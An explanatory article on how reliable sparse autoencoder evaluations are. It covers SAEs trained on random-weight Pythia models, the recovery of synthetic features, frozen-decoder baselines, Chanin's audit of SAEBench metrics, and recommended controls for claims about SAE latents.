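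An SAE trains without labels, so there are none to randomise. Researchers have randomised the model or parts of the SAE instead.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

If SAE latents describe what a model has learned, an SAE should find much less in a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. In the automated interpretation test, a language model used each latent's description to judge whether the latent had really fired on the marked tokens in a passage.

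For the largest model, latents from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. The random versions scored lower for the smallest models, and Anthropic had found a clear difference in 2023 for single-layer models.

Heap and colleagues also included a control designed to fail. They fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that "sun" had a different vector every time it occurred. Interpretability scores fell almost to chance. This helps to explain the main result. In a model with random weights, "sun" still enters as the same vector each time, and the random layers scramble it in much the same way. An SAE can therefore have a latent for the token "sun", and a description of that latent can be correct.

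The mathematics is simple for a layer that only multiplies by a random matrix *W*. If the input is a sparse combination *Dz* of some directions *D*, the output is

$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

which is the same sparse list *z* with new directions. Real layers do more than multiply. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to make their inputs even easier to describe sparsely. They couldn't tell whether random models mostly preserve the structure of text or add some of their own.

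The trained and random models did differ in a way that the interpretability scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. A latent that fires only on "sun" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models. High entropy together with an accurate description suggests a category broader than a single word. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the latents from the noise control also had it.

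So the descriptions weren't necessarily wrong. "The token 'sun'" is a good category, but it was in the text before the model processed it, so a high average score can't show that a model learned its categories. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and other researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the interpretation procedure. Karvonen's own 2024 work with colleagues points to a limit on the finding, because SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Recognising a fork by a knight takes more than recognising one input token, so a random model has less of this structure to extract.

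### Recovering 3,200 known features

Researchers can also build data whose features they know, and check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together. They gave the SAEs favorable settings, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

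When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which applies its limit across a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Matryoshka SAEs and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, also recovered almost none. All three still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

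In a more realistic version, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Top-k recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Reconstruction is such a poor guide probably because features in this version fire at very uneven rates. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all firings, while the rarer half account for less than 1 per cent. An SAE could ignore the rarer half and lose almost no explained variance. That matters if the feature you care about is rare, such as a hidden trigger.

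The 7 to 9 per cent shouldn't be carried over to real models, though. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would only be harder, because real features are correlated and the artificial ones weren't. But the artificial features were also unusually crowded. If you read one feature by its dot product, the 19 others typically shift the reading by about

$$\sqrt{19/100} \approx 0.44$$

compared with a signal of 1. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, 160 active features in random directions would shift it by only about 0.26. The success of top-k may not carry over either. On Gemma's real activations, partly random versions of the top-k SAE came close to the fully trained one, as they did for the other designs.

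### Freezing part of the SAE

The study is best known for those partly random versions. In the frozen decoder baseline, the latents' directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder baseline, the decoder learns, but the rules for when latents fire stay random except for their thresholds. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the encoder learns freely, and each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

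These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing with one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | no figure in the text | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

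According to the study's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline got all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. The study doesn't identify the baseline that scored 0.87 on interpretability, though the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88 is close.

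It is fair to criticise each test using whichever baseline scores best on it, since one worthless SAE with a high score is enough to discredit a test. But this doesn't show that a single random SAE could pass all the tests. The criticism also holds only if the baseline is worthless, which is doubtful for the soft-frozen decoder.

Let *s* be a latent's random starting direction and *t* a feature that it could usefully represent. In 2,304 dimensions, the two are almost certainly close to right angles. The latent can then move to

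$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,t$$

This vector has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the start, which satisfies the restriction, and 0.6 with the feature. The random part, with weight 0.8, does limited harm because *s* is also nearly at right angles to the other features.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This makes a close match practically impossible for an arbitrary feature, but a latent can carry a feature without closely matching it. Their own results with stricter limits support this objection. The table arranges them by how much of each direction could be learned:

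| Required similarity to the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Going from no restriction to a limit of 0.95 costs 0.04 on editing. Removing the small learned part that remains costs another 0.12. Explained variance follows the same pattern. The soft-frozen decoder therefore does well largely because of what it learns. (The frozen decoder in the previous table explained more variance because its starting directions had the same covariance as real activations, so it wasn't purely random either.)

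Probing scores barely change in the lower four rows because a probe uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder produces, and the encoder was free to learn in every row. The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that random categories can pass the test. The frozen encoder is a better control for probing and interpretability, and it did worse on both. Most of its latents scored 0.7 or less on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5.

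On RAVEL, the editing test, an edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5 because it preserves the other attributes. In one run on Llama 3 8B, a frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Even the trained SAEs hardly edited anything at that Llama layer or at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, so it means little that the baselines matched them there. At layer 12 of Gemma, where editing worked, both fully frozen versions were clearly worse than the trained SAE.

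Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, with three training seeds each. Three seeds are too few to treat the other 19 as ties, but the gaps in probing are small. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. These correlations must still be real, because the probe is scored on new examples, where a lucky choice of latent wouldn't help. A direction that points only slightly towards a concept carries some information about it, but that is far from enough to make the direction a category for that concept.

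Other tests separate trained and random SAEs more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accepts that the scores can be high even when the directions have changed little, but it also cites a test by Makelov and colleagues that distinguishes a frozen decoder from a trained one. The test measures how well a few latents control a model's answer when it must work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores for how well latents matched human annotations fell sharply for both controls. One existing metric, MS, hardly changed, and another, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

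The study by Korznikov and colleagues therefore supports the conclusion that several standard scores are much easier to do well on than they look, and that reconstruction can be good when an SAE has missed most features. Despite its headline figures, it doesn't establish that the latents of trained SAEs are no better than random ones. The researchers themselves present it as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

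### Auditing SAEBench

Most comparisons of SAE designs now rely on SAEBench, the collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues assembled. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures. Chanin, who helped to create SAEBench, starts from five requirements for a good metric:

- It should give higher scores to SAEs that recover the true features better, where those are known.
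- It should rise during training, or at least not fall steadily.
- It should give the same SAE nearly the same score each time.
- It should separate different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
- It should rank SAEs in the same order when someone changes a setting that isn't supposed to matter.

No single experiment can test all five, so the audit used three checks. The simplest was to score one SAE from Gemma Scope five times with different random seeds. The SAE didn't change, so any variation came from the test. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference worth trusting between two SAEs, each scored once, is

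$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 is there because both scores vary, and the 2.78 allows for having estimated *s* from only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest difference worth trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
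| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest difference that can be trusted is almost as large as the score. In probing with one latent, a gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a frozen baseline is just below what a single comparison can detect. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents per SAE to measure interpretability. At that sample size, Chanin's scores varied enough to put the threshold at about 0.04, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is too small to show either that the trained SAE was better or that the two were equal. These thresholds are approximate because the noise differed by up to a factor of two between SAEs.

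Chanin also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. One set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs at different levels of sparsity. Their scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training with 500 latents removed. For two of the four SAEs, spurious correlation removal also fell at the standard setting of 10. Someone who trusted these scores would conclude that training makes an SAE worse.

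The other set had four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested levels they used, which is closer to the choices researchers usually face. Chanin trained each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly differed between the variants by more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's combined score and probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five. On several of the remaining tests, a different variant scored best with each seed.

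Chanin also compared how the tests ranked the SAEs. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for the very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar ones. Some of this drop is expected because rankings won't match closely when the SAEs are all about equally good. Still, the low correlation means that a small win on one test is little reason to expect a win on another. Even probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to give opposing rankings, with a correlation of −0.4.

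### Building the right answers

A test could give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose artificial activations are more realistic than independent random features. It has 16,384 features, each with its own random direction *d*, and computes an activation as

$$x = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

where c_i is the strength of feature *i*, usually zero, and *b* is a fixed offset. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, which imitate hierarchies such as animal, dog and poodle. Each tree has one feature at the top, then 4, 16 and 64 at the levels below. A feature can fire only if the one above it does, and features that share a parent never fire together. Some features are far more common than others. The SAE sees only *x*, while the researchers know every direction and every firing.

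Researchers who know the true features can score an SAE in two ways. The first score is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, with each latent paired with a different feature. The second is an F1 score for how well each latent's firing matches that of its best-matching feature. The two scores don't always peak at the same L0, so even researchers who know all the features have some choice about which SAE to call the best.

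Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and gave them artificial versions of the SAEBench tests. One probing task was to tell whether feature 1,347 was firing. Others combined features to imitate human concepts like "capital L or lowercase l". As a negative control, some tasks used features so rare that an SAE of that size wouldn't be expected to learn them. Chanin had to leave out automated interpretation and RAVEL because the artificial features have no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit.

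Probing did reasonably well. With one latent, the correlation between the probing score and the match in directions was 0.70 for single features that the SAEs should have learned and 0.01 for the negative controls. But probing was too easy a test to separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

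Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the match in directions at its standard setting (−0.03). For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 when the test removed 10 latents and −0.64 when it removed 500. One likely reason is that a good SAE keeps the unwanted concept in very few latents, so removing hundreds mostly destroys other information. Even at 10 latents, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The earlier finding that Matryoshka SAEs did best on them should therefore carry little weight, though the results on absorption don't depend on it.

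The audit also included stricter random controls than the frozen baselines. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but contributed another latent's direction. Chanin also built a fully random SAE with the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, three datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
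| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

So the tests can tell a real SAE from a completely random one. But probing and automated interpretation don't use the latents' directions, so a frozen decoder is a weak control for those two tests. The random SAE also scored 0.74 on probing, where guessing would score 0.5. Without learning anything, it achieved about two-thirds of the real SAE's gain over guessing.

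The two tests that Chanin recommends dropping easily detected the shuffled decoder. A test can therefore detect an obviously broken SAE and still be useless for choosing between two working ones.

Failure on synthetic data is a better reason to reject a method than success is to trust it, because synthetic data has limits that better engineering won't remove. Every activation in SynthSAEBench is built as a sum of separate directions, so the benchmark can't show whether real models work that way, and it contains nothing like the circle of weekdays. It has one correct list of features by construction, so an SAE's success on it doesn't show that real models have such a list. Nothing downstream uses the activations, so the benchmark can't test whether a category has a causal role. The rankings can also depend on details of the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often features fired or how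 much their strengths varied, the correlation for spurious correlation removal at its standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

### Controls to report

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings, and reporting the gap on each test instead of a single pass or fail. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) already does something similar for SAEs on image models. Its controls with random decoders needed more active latents than the trained SAEs and still reconstructed the activations less well. Given Chanin's results, researchers should also add a fully random SAE with the same L0, and a shuffled decoder when they make claims about directions.

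Those controls apply to whole SAEs. A claim about one category, such as "this latent stands for words that start with S", needs its own controls, which depend on the claim:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The latent detects S-words | The best latent that the same search finds in a fully random SAE, scored on new words |
| A probe can read the category | The same probe trained on a random set of words of the same size |
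| The model learned the category | The same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights |
| The model uses the category | An equally large change along a random direction |
| The label is right | Labels from other latents, and near misses such as "cent" |
| One SAE represents it better than another | Several training seeds, and a gap larger than the test's own noise |

The search needs a control because a researcher may look through tens of thousands of latents to find one that fits. Suppose there are only 20 labelled examples, half of them positive, and 73,728 latents that fire at random, with a 50% chance on each example. About 15 of these latents will classify at least 18 of the examples correctly. Such chance matches disappear if the researcher has thousands of examples or tests the chosen latent on a fresh set. Examples are plentiful for spelling, but a researcher looking for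 deception may have only a few dozen.
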